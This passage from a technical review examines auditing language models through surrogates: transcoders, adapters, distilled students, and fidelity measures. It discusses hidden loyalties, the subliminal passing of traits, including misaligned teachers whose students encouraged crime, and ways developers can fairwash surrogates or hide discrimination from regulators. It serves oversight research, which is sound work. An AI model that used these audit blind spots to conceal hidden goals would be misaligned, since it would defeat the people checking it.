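The word "National" had almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. With attention frozen, a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, was asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified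 1945 as correct. An auditor who wanted to know why a model relied on one part of a prompt and ignored another would have the same problem.

Error terms also limit the graph because they have no incoming edges. The trace stops when it reaches one, so any mechanism behind it stays hidden.

A graph also covers only one prompt. The weights between features are the same on every prompt, but with millions of features, many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together in the data. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to unrelated concepts. They got a clearer picture by also accounting for how often features are active together, but the result then depends on the text they sampled. A connection that matters only on very rare prompts could disappear from the list.

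### Why the fidelity figures differ

Ameisen and colleagues report that a replacement model picks the same top token as its target about 50% of the time. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 98.7% in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how small language models store and use facts about a person. Their prompts cover three tasks: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory.

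| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 0.6B, with 28 layers |
| In place of the MLP layers | Cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features in total | A separate transcoder for each layer, with 163,840 features each |
| Attention | Computed by the replacement model | Not specified for this test |
| Error terms | None | Not specified for this test |
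| Prompts | Random short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text | 50 prompts for each of the three tasks |
| Tokens compared | Only those the target predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence | The first token of content in a structured reply |
| Same top token | About 50% | 98.7% |

The choice of tokens alone could account for much of the difference. If the target gives its first choice a probability of 0.41 and its second 0.39, a tiny error can reverse their order, but a first choice with a probability of 0.95 stays first despite much larger errors. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately removed the easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher than half. Barez and colleagues give the figure simply as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, which makes the replacement model sound worse than the test shows. By contrast, in one of Mao and colleagues'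 three tasks, the model chooses between four words ("ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" and "NONE"), so few answers are plausible.

The missing details about the higher figure matter even more. Mao and colleagues use local replacement models with error terms to trace circuits. If they also used error terms and frozen attention to measure agreement, the two models would match by construction, apart from rounding. The average KL divergence in their test was only 0.0004, roughly the effect of changing a token's probability from 0.900 to 0.891. That would be impressive if they tested a full replacement model, but unremarkable if they tested a local one.

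The sample is also small, with the models agreeing on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%). Even if the test used a full replacement model, the true rate of disagreement on prompts of this kind could be nearly 5%. Mao and colleagues found no working circuits for two of the tasks in this model, and they use the 98.7% agreement to argue that poor transcoders weren't the reason. That is a narrower claim than saying the replacement model can stand in for the target.

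Neither test measures how often a full replacement model without error terms agrees with the deployed model on prompts from actual use, and an auditor would need that figure.

### Other measures of a good replacement

*CLT-Forge* reports a "replacement score" of about 0.8 for its transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In an attribution graph, this score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features, not error terms. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a full replacement model would pick the same token as the original model 80% of the time.

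Reconstruction error, which measures how closely transcoders copy the MLP outputs, is not a reliable guide to how well the replacement model matches the target's predictions either. For Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoders, it was about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested transcoders against a simpler replacement for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The simpler replacement keeps only the most active of the original neurons and corrects the output with a trained linear map. It had a much higher reconstruction error than the transcoders but a lower KL divergence from the target's predictions. Some of what transcoders learn to reproduce therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

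Their results also suggest that the features an auditor reads depend partly on the transcoder's random starting point. They trained transcoders for the same layer from different random starting points and looked for features that appeared in more than one run. About 30% of features had a close match in another run when the transcoders had about 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when they had a million. Two auditors who each trained a large transcoder on the same layer would therefore find mostly different features. Features that closely follow a single neuron of the original layer were much more stable, with about nine in ten appearing again.

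Results can also depend on how researchers run the test. They can give every transcoder the target's own activations, let errors from earlier transcoders carry into later ones, or replace only one layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with their own method, which splits a model's weights into simple parts. They found that their method was more robust than transcoders trained on the model's final output when the test procedure differed from the training procedure.

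### Transcoder adapters

A full replacement model must reproduce everything that the MLP layers do, including grammar and general knowledge. If the auditor only wants to know what a particular round of training changed, a smaller task may be enough. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, keep the MLP layers of the model from before that training and add a transcoder beside each one to supply the difference:

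MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

Their target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek made it by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the researchers used as their base model. The replacement model combines the target's attention layers with the base model's MLP layers, and training changes only the added transcoders, or adapters. The training loss includes the KL divergence between the replacement's and the target's outputs, the error in their internal activations, and a penalty for active features. The researchers also borrowed Gao and colleagues' bridging losses, which are computed on hybrids that switch once between the replacement and the target.

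To measure output fidelity, they ran the models on five million tokens of the target's own writing and counted how often the models' most likely next token differed from the target's. They call this the top-1 error.

| Model compared with the target | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid: the target with the base model's MLP layers | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapters (on average 0.1 active features per layer and token) | 13.6% |
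| Hybrid with the densest adapters (10 active features) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLP layers retrained directly | 8.5% |

The hybrid shows how much of the target's behaviour comes from its attention layers and other parts that the adapters don't model. The model with retrained MLP layers shows roughly what is achievable with the researchers' training data, which differed from the data DeepSeek used. The densest adapters close about 96% of the gap between these two models, and they use far fewer active features than the 20 to 200 typical of transcoders that reproduce a whole MLP layer.

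A top-1 error of 9.2% means agreement on about 91% of tokens, but like Mao and colleagues' figure, this is not comparable with Anthropic's 50%. The test includes easy tokens, and even the base model agrees with the target on 61% of them. The remaining errors also add up in long answers. In an answer of 4,000 tokens, which is typical for the target on one set of mathematics problems, the replacement model's top token would differ from the target's at about 370 positions. Many of these differences may be harmless choices of wording, and the replacement models produce coherent answers of about the same length as the target's. They typically recover 50% to 90% of the accuracy that the base model gained from reasoning training.

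Hu and colleagues also replaced only some of the target's layers (the first few, the last few, or a single one) with the corresponding layers of the replacement model, and measured the KL divergence of the output. The divergence was always lower than when they replaced every layer, and fell steadily as they kept more of the target. This suggests that each adapter does the job of its own layer and that later adapters don't compensate for the errors of earlier ones. Swapping a single middle layer requires switching between models twice, so it is close to the test that Gao and colleagues' bridge training left out.

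The bridging losses were important for this result. An adapter trained without them still had activations that looked close to the target's, but the output was considerably worse after partial swaps. A small activation error therefore did not show that the layers were interchangeable. The swap results are averages over ordinary reasoning text, so they do not rule out a layer that behaves differently on a rare prompt.

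The researchers also used the adapters to study why reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait". They traced this behaviour to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the replacement model shortened its answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. Suppressing the same features in the target also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy.

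Adapters would be most useful to an auditor who worries that later training added something to a model, such as the hidden loyalties in AuditBench. They do not explain anything the base model already did, because its MLP layers remain as hard to read as before. They also miss changes to attention. The replacement model copies its attention layers from the target, so it would reproduce a behaviour that training had put in those layers without giving the auditor any feature to find.

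## Distilled students as surrogates

Bridges and transcoders both require access to the target's activations, but distillation requires only its outputs. An auditor runs the target (the teacher) on a set of inputs, records its outputs, and trains a student to reproduce them. Developers mostly use distillation to make a copy of a large model that is cheaper to run. It appeals to auditors because they can do it using only a commercial model's answers, and because the student can take any form, including one that a person can read.

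A student language model can learn from two kinds of record. Hard labels are the tokens the teacher wrote, and the student learns to give each of them a high probability:

L_hard = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the teacher's t-th token and q is the student's probability for it. Soft labels are the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and the student learns to match the whole distribution:

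L_soft = Σₜ KL(pₜ, qₜ)

Soft labels carry more information per token, but outsiders can't get them in full from a commercial model.

Neither loss refers to the internals of either model. Bridge training, by contrast, compares activations before every sublayer, and a transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of one particular MLP layer. A student can have a different number of layers from its teacher, or no layers at all, and its training rewards the right output however the student computes it. If an auditor finds a suspicious mechanism in a student, the training therefore gives her no indication of where to look for it in the target. Engineers who replace slow simulations with quick approximations face a similar limit. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of their methods, warns that the resulting explanations describe the approximation,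 and apply to the simulator only as far as the data, the sampling and the accuracy of the fit allow.

### A student of a risk score

Readable students are easiest to build for models that score people from a short list of named inputs, such as age and income. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) developed an early audit using such students in *Distill-and-Compare*. They assumed that the auditor can't query the model and has only past records, each with some inputs, the model's score, and what happened to the person later.

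They trained an additive student to minimise the average squared difference between its output and the score:

g(y) = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the prediction, and g converts it to another scale if it is a probability. Each hᵢ is a curve showing how much input i adds to the prediction at each value of that input, and each hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. A person can plot and inspect all of them.

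The researchers then trained a second model of the same form on the same records to predict the real outcome, such as whether the person defaulted on a loan. Both models add up one curve per input, so an auditor can subtract one model's curve for an input from the other's. Where the student's curve is higher, the risk score is higher than the outcomes support.

Two tests of the method used scores whose workings were partly public. The first was a simple rule for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon, which gave three points for a suspicious object and one point for each of two other signs. The student recovered these three numbers from data with 40 inputs and gave the other inputs zero. The second was a Chicago Police score. The police said their model used eight of the 16 inputs in the data, and the student gave weight only to those eight.

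Tan and colleagues also audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Prior offences had similar effects in the student and the outcome model, but the student assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white people, than the outcomes supported. The researchers caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination.

The student also fitted COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of about two points on a scale from 1 to 10. A more complex kind of model did no better, so the student's simple form did not cause the poor fit. The researchers suspected that COMPAS used inputs missing from their data, and they devised a test for this. If a score uses a missing input that helps to predict outcomes, the student and the outcome model will tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13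 for COMPAS, and close to zero for the other scores. A missing input could therefore explain some of the apparent difference by race. The test cannot detect a missing input that is unrelated to the outcome. Leaving out such an input would not make the outcome model less accurate, so the errors would not correlate.

Tan and colleagues gave the student race and gender as inputs, even where the score might not use them. If a score relies on income, and income differs by race, the student may use race as a stand-in for income. Its curve for race then shows a pattern in the scores, but does not establish that the original model received race as an input.

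A strength of the method is that the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. In data from the lender Lending Club, for example, having a mortgage in 2007 and 2008 raised the real risk of default much more than it raised the student's prediction. The researchers suggest that the company was slow to update its model during the housing crisis.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

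Tan and colleagues could not check their conclusions about COMPAS because its workings are secret. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting flaws in their own models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang did this with models that predict patients' outcomes after a stroke.

They used records from the International Stroke Trial, with 25 inputs per patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained four kinds of model (a logistic regression, an additive model, a set of decision trees and a small neural network) to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted a different kind of flaw in each copy, so 24 of the 32 audited models had a flaw.

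The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. It could send a model any invented patient and receive the predicted log-odds, but it had no access to the model's internals or the patient data. It audited each model three times in separate sessions. In each reply, it wrote a surrogate as a formula and listed the problems it had found. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

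Astra's surrogates had an average gap of 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogate, which Liu and Yang fitted by a standard method. The gap for Astra's surrogates was smallest for the logistic regressions, at 0.010, and largest for the neural networks, at 0.269. Their greater accuracy came with longer formulas, which had a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. Liu and Yang say that a researcher can test the longer surrogates, but a clinician can't understand them at a glance.

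Astra found almost all the planted flaws. So did a script that the researchers wrote for comparison:

| Planted flaw | Effect on the model | Runs in which Astra found it | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Predicts too low a risk for patients who meet two or three conditions | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversal | Treats a known risk factor as protective | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
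| Step | Risk jumps up or down at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 69 successes in 72 runs amount to 23 in 24 tests. Astra missed the flaw in a logistic regression that predicted death, which treated a visuospatial disorder (trouble perceiving where things are) as protective. This was the smallest of the reversals, and changed the predictions for 18% of patients by an average of 0.58 in log-odds.

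The miss probably came from the inspection, not from a poor match between the surrogate and the target. Leaving out the reversal would have added about 0.10 to the average gap for that model (18% of 0.58), more than the combined gaps for all eight logistic regressions. Astra therefore probably wrote at least part of the reversed effect into its formula but didn't list it as a problem.

The high success rate is only indirect evidence for auditing through surrogates. Astra could query the model itself throughout, so the result doesn't show that someone who had only the formula would have found the flaws. The flaws were also large. The subgroup and step flaws shifted predictions by one unit of log-odds, enough to turn a 50% risk into about 27% or 73%. Most affected more than 5% of patients, and even the narrowest affected about 1%. A language model that misbehaves only on a rare phrase would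 be much harder to catch with a similar number of queries.

Of the 1,089 problems Astra reported that the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these were real but too small or too local to pass, such as a minor step at one age. However, 15% of the checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find in the model. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, but a user who doesn't know whether a model is flawed can't rely on that order. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six runs.

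None of the script's reports failed the check, but the comparison favours it because Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to expect when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors.

### A faithful tree can hide discrimination

A student can copy its teacher perfectly and still mislead its readers. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, prove this for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of simple questions. They imagine a bank that lends to elves only if they earn more than 10 coins a month, and never lends to ogres. A regulator requires the bank to train a decision tree on its own decisions but, to keep the tree readable, looks only at the first few levels. Before working out the proof, Wilhelm and Zweig expected a question about species to appear near the top.

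The standard procedure builds a tree from the top down. At each point, it chooses the question that leaves the purest groups, where a pure group contains only approvals or only refusals. The usual measure of impurity for a group with a share p of approvals is

Gini = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The procedure averages it over the groups that a question creates, weighted by size.

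In a sample of ten applicants, six are elves, five earn more than 10 coins, and three are both. The bank approves only those three. Splitting on salary leaves an average impurity of 0.24, and splitting on species leaves 0.30, so the tree splits on salary first. If the sample had contained fewer elves than high earners, the tree would have split on species first. Both trees make the same decisions as the bank, so the regulator can't use a measure of agreement to choose between them. Because the order of the splits depends on the sample, a bank that chooses the sample can push the species split below the level where the regulator stops reading.

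The same thing can happen with a balanced sample if the discrimination is only partial. Suppose half the applicants are elves and half are ogres. In each group, a quarter have a low salary, half a medium salary and a quarter a high one. The bank refuses everyone with a low salary, approves everyone with a high salary, and approves only the elves among those with a medium salary. Half of all ogres are refused loans that elves on the same salary would get. Splitting low salaries from the rest leaves an impurity of 0.333, while splitting by species leaves 0.375, so the tree still splits on salary first.

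These are toy examples with a few independent inputs, and the discrimination is not hard to find in other ways. A complete tree would include the question about species at some level, and counting loans by species would show that no ogre gets one. But the danger grows as the target becomes more complicated, because a complete tree gets longer and regulators have more reason to shorten it. Astra's surrogates for the stroke models, by contrast, were accurate but too long to read easily.

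### What passes from teacher to student

A decision tree starts out empty, so everything in it comes from its training data. A student language model usually starts from an already trained model, so its behaviour comes partly from that model and partly from the teacher. An auditor who finds no hidden loyalty in the student has to ask whether the student would have picked one up from a teacher that had it.

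If the teacher shows the loyalty in its answers, the student can learn it by ordinary imitation. The harder case is a trait that never appears in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such traits can still pass to a student, which they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. According to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a Spanish news report on the *Nature* article, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. More worryingly, students of misaligned teachers encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

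EFE reports that this happened mainly when the teacher and the student came from the same model. A short calculation shows why a shared start helps. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On the training prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

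Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

This value is never negative, so training on the teacher's numbers never moves the student away from the change that made the teacher like owls, and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

Researchers disagreed about whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because both models need the same internal links between a trait and the numbers it makes more likely. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise. They varied what the teacher and student had in common, using Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. They counted a student as having picked up the teacher's favourite animal only if it gave that animal a higher probability than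 any student of an unbiased teacher did.

| Teacher and student | Share of students that acquired the preference | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
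| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

These figures are for students trained on numbers. They show that traits can pass between unrelated models, but most students don't acquire them, and those that do usually acquire them weakly. Some effects were larger, including a rise of 61 points in one pair that shared neither starting weights nor data order. The largest often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

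*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference. It treats a trait as a direction in the teacher's activations. Part of that direction is specific to the teacher, so a different model can't make full use of it. The paper also found that some preferences, including those for raccoons and frogs, did not pass even between copies of the same model.

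Results were different when Tang and colleagues used soft labels, with students writing their own text and learning from the teacher's full probabilities at each token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 it passed more strongly than from a teacher built on the student's own starting model. Much of this seems to be ordinary imitation, since a teacher with this preference gives bear-related words slightly higher probabilities even in text about something else, and the student can copy that. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, the effect fell sharply, and almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. Full probabilities can therefore carry traces of a trait that the teacher's text does not show, so auditors have a reason to ask developers for those probabilities.

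An auditor would also be more likely to train a student on ordinary answers than on lists of numbers. In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher that favored something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions, and a filter removed every answer that referred to what it favored. Students trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when they were different models from the teacher. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work that found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered text, which people and language models could often spot.

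Training settings also affect whether a student picks up its teacher's traits, so a student may seem free of a trait only because of how it was trained. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they updated all the weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a rank-1 adapter, which makes a very simple change to each weight matrix, it did so 87% of the time. Penalties that kept the student close to its starting weights also strengthened the transfer, as did more varied training data.

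An auditor's choice of questions can also hide a student's trait. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many of the students in these experiments answered "Qwen", the name of their own model, but they mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. In experiments with 30 colour preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same trait, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss the related one.

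The main risk for an auditor is that a student may look clean only because its starting model was clean. If the target has a hidden loyalty that the answers used to train the student don't reveal, a student built on an unrelated model will probably not acquire it, so auditing the student would probably give the same result whether or not the target had the loyalty. The auditor could also wrongly attribute to the target a fault that the student got from its starting model. A student may also be too weak to show a dangerous skill that the target has.

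A student is most likely to inherit a hidden trait if it starts from the same model as the target. But outsiders usually can't obtain the starting model of a commercial product, and a student built on it would be about as hard to interpret as the target. A weight-sparse student would be easier to interpret, but it has to start from different weights.

An auditor could measure how well traits pass from target to student before relying on a student. She could ask the developer to train a known, harmless trait into a copy of the target, distil that copy in the same way, and check whether the student acquires the trait. If it doesn't, failing to find other traits in the student is only weak evidence that the target lacks them. A positive result would be more encouraging but not conclusive, because most of the evidence concerns simple preferences, such as favourite animals, and a loyalty that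 appears only in certain situations might not pass in the same way.

### When the developer chooses the student

A student can miss something even when the developer provides it in good faith, but a developer with something to hide can also choose a student because of what it misses. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini et al., NeurIPS 2022) studies a version of this called fairwashing, in which a company whose model treats two groups unequally gives the auditor a readable surrogate that agrees with the model on most decisions but looks fairer.

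Many different surrogates can match a target about equally well overall but make their mistakes on different people, so some show much less inequality than others. A company can look for a surrogate whose mistakes make two groups' results look more equal, and a high overall fidelity score does not rule this out.

The researchers measure unfairness as the difference between the two groups' approval rates. They prove that even an honest surrogate will understate it unless it copies the target perfectly. Suppose the surrogate approves a share T of the people the target approves and a share F of those it refuses, and that both shares are the same in each group. Then

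gap in the surrogate = (T − F) × gap in the target

If the target approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 20 points. A surrogate that approves 90% of the people the target approves and 10% of the people it rejects, in both groups, approves 58% and 42%, so its gap is 16 points. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a company cheated just because its surrogate looks fairer than its model.

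FRAUD-Detect, the test that Shamsabadi and colleagues propose, examines where the surrogate and the target disagree. It calculates T and F separately for each group, along with the corresponding rates for refusals, and measures the difference between the groups as a KL divergence. A surrogate should make similar mistakes in both groups unless it has been manipulated, because hiding the inequality requires different mistakes in each. If the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, the test reports fairwashing. The auditor needs only the two models' decisions and each person's group.

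The researchers tried the test on three datasets with four kinds of target and two kinds of surrogate. The divergence rose with the strength of the manipulation. In one case, halving the surrogate's apparent gap quadrupled the divergence.

They also considered a company that knows about the test and tries to stay below the threshold. For one model with a gap of 21.4 points, a threshold of 0.2 let the company present a surrogate with no gap at all. With a threshold of 0.1, the company could hide at most half the gap, by presenting a surrogate with a gap of 10.7 points. A lower threshold leaves less room for manipulation but makes the auditor more likely to accuse an honest company whose surrogate happens to fit one group better.

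FRAUD-Detect helps show whether someone manipulated the surrogate, but not whether the target is fair. The auditor can assess the target's fairness more simply by calculating its approval rates directly from the same data.

She has no such shortcut for a hidden loyalty in a language model, because she doesn't know which prompts would reveal it. The idea behind the test might still help. If she suspects a loyalty to one government, she could compare how well the student matches the target on prompts about that government and on similar prompts about others. A worse match on the prompts about the suspected government would be a reason to distrust the student. The comparison can help only if she already suspects the loyalty and the target behaves differently on at least some of the prompts she tries.

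A more basic safeguard is for the auditor to train the student herself. She would then choose the starting model, prompts and training settings, and could train several students to see whether her conclusions depend on those choices. This would stop the developer from picking a flattering student, but not from controlling the answers the students learn from. Wilhelm and Zweig consider a similar case, in which the regulator supplies the sample and the bank supplies only its decisions. They show that the bank can sometimes adjust its other lending criteria so that the question about species still comes last in the tree.

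## Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

Most measures of how well a bridge, replacement model or student matches its target compare outputs. An auditor who has traced why a surrogate recommends something also needs to know whether the target recommends it for the same reason. She can test part of this without access to either model's internals, by removing a piece of the prompt and comparing how the two models' answers change.

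### Two kinds of fidelity

The simplest measure of output fidelity, or agreement in outputs, is the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first. This ignores confidence, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% matches one that gives it 99%. The KL divergence compares the probabilities as well. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can also compare log-odds:

ℓ(x) = log P(yes | x) − log P(no | x)

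The log-odds are zero when the model gives both answers equal probability, and a value of 3 means a probability of about 95% for "yes" if no other answer is possible. Output fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds over many prompts. It ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect linear relationship).

How closely a surrogate appears to match its target depends on the measure. If the surrogate's log-odds are always half the target's, the two models always give the same answer and their log-odds are perfectly correlated. But where the target gives "yes" a probability of 98%, the surrogate gives it 88%, so the KL divergence is not zero.

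A common way to measure attribution fidelity, or agreement about which parts of the input drive the output, is to delete one segment of the prompt at a time, such as a sentence, and record the change in log-odds:

aᵢ(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without segment i)

The attribution aᵢ is positive if segment i pushes the model towards "yes". Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' attributions over all the segments of many prompts. For a prompt with N segments, the auditor has to run each model N + 1 times, but she needs only the probabilities of the two answers.

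Suppose a company asks two models whether to renew a contract and gives them two sentences: "The supplier delivered every order on time last year. Its head office is in Norway."

| Prompt | Surrogate's log-odds | Target's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 3.0 (95% yes) | 3.0 (95% yes) |
| Without the delivery record | 0.0 (50% yes) | 2.5 (92% yes) |
| Without the country | 2.5 (92% yes) | 0.0 (50% yes) |

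On the full prompt, the two models' outputs match perfectly by any measure of fidelity. But the surrogate's attributions are 3.0 for the delivery record and 0.5 for the country, while the target's are 0.5 and 3.0. An auditor who studied only the surrogate would report that the supplier's country hardly matters, although the target relies on it far more than on the delivery record. Comparing outputs would reveal this difference only if some prompts mentioned the country without a good delivery record, or a good delivery record without the country.

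### Eleven models compared

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured both kinds of fidelity for 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They ran five themselves and accessed the other six through interfaces that return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compared all 55 pairs of models.

Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage containing the evidence. They deleted one sentence at a time from the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question. They also used ANLI (deciding whether a text supports or contradicts a statement, in three rounds of tests), WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a gap) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension). The table gives the median over pairs of models.

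| Test | Output fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Agreement in attention | How well attention predicts attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.949 | 0.016 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 | 0.948 | 0.011 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.950 | 0.015 |
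| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers and need a generalised form of the squared correlation, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others. Output fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across the seven settings.

An attribution fidelity of 0.451 means one model's attributions account for 45% of the variation in another's. Random variation between runs explains little of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five times and calculated that this variation alone would still allow any pair to score at least 0.913.

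Some of the agreement does not depend on the content of the sentences. Deleting the question, for example, tends to move every model away from the answer it gave. To estimate this effect, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The shuffled attributions scored 0.175. For sentences in the passage alone, the shuffled attributions scored 0.017 and the real ones scored 0.404, so the models do agree to some extent about which evidence matters.

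The agreement is much weaker for single words. Random variation can't be the cause, because attribution fidelity also fell from 0.399 to 0.165 among the five models that give identical results on every run. An auditor's claim that a target reacts to the name of a particular government is about single words, so a good score for sentences would not be enough to support it.

### Similar attention, different reasons

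An auditor who can see inside both models can compare their attention patterns, but similar patterns are weak evidence that the models reason alike. The five open models distributed their attention in very similar ways, yet the amount of attention a sentence received barely indicated whether it pushed a model towards "yes" or "no".

This comparison is slightly unfair because a sentence can receive a lot of attention whichever way it pushes the answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also compared attention with the absolute value of each attribution. Average attention then accounted for 20% of the variation over all segments and about 14% over sentences in the passage.

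The distance a deletion moved the model's final activations was a better internal signal. For sentences in the passage, this distance in one model accounted for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. It can help an auditor find the sentences that matter, but it does not show how they affect the answer.

The researchers also tested how models respond to new instructions, since developers often change the instructions of deployed systems. They gave all 11 models ten alternative system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) on the third round of ANLI. Under the same instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had similar log-odds, with an output fidelity of about 0.84. But the changes that new instructions caused in one model hardly predicted the changes in the other, with a squared correlation of 0.095 for this pair and an average of 0.092 over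 all pairs. Testing new instructions on a surrogate is therefore a poor way to predict how they will change the target's answers.

### Agreement that comes from knowing the answer

Comparing 0.718 with 0.451 exaggerates the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons. Suppose two models have log-odds that average +3 on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and −3 on the others, with deviations of about 1 that are unrelated between the models. The correlation is zero within each group of questions, but the squared correlation over equal numbers of both is (9/10)² = 0.81, because both models usually answer correctly. Shared accuracy raises agreement on attributions much less, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so anything that raises both equally cancels out.

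Chlenski and colleagues repeated their BoolQ analysis for each correct answer separately:

| Questions | Output fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher output fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
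| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap largely closes among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses on questions that both models get right. The reversal calls for some caution, because keeping only the questions both models get right also removes much of the range in log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. But the results show that the 0.718 mostly reflects agreement on which answer is right, and much less on how confident to be.

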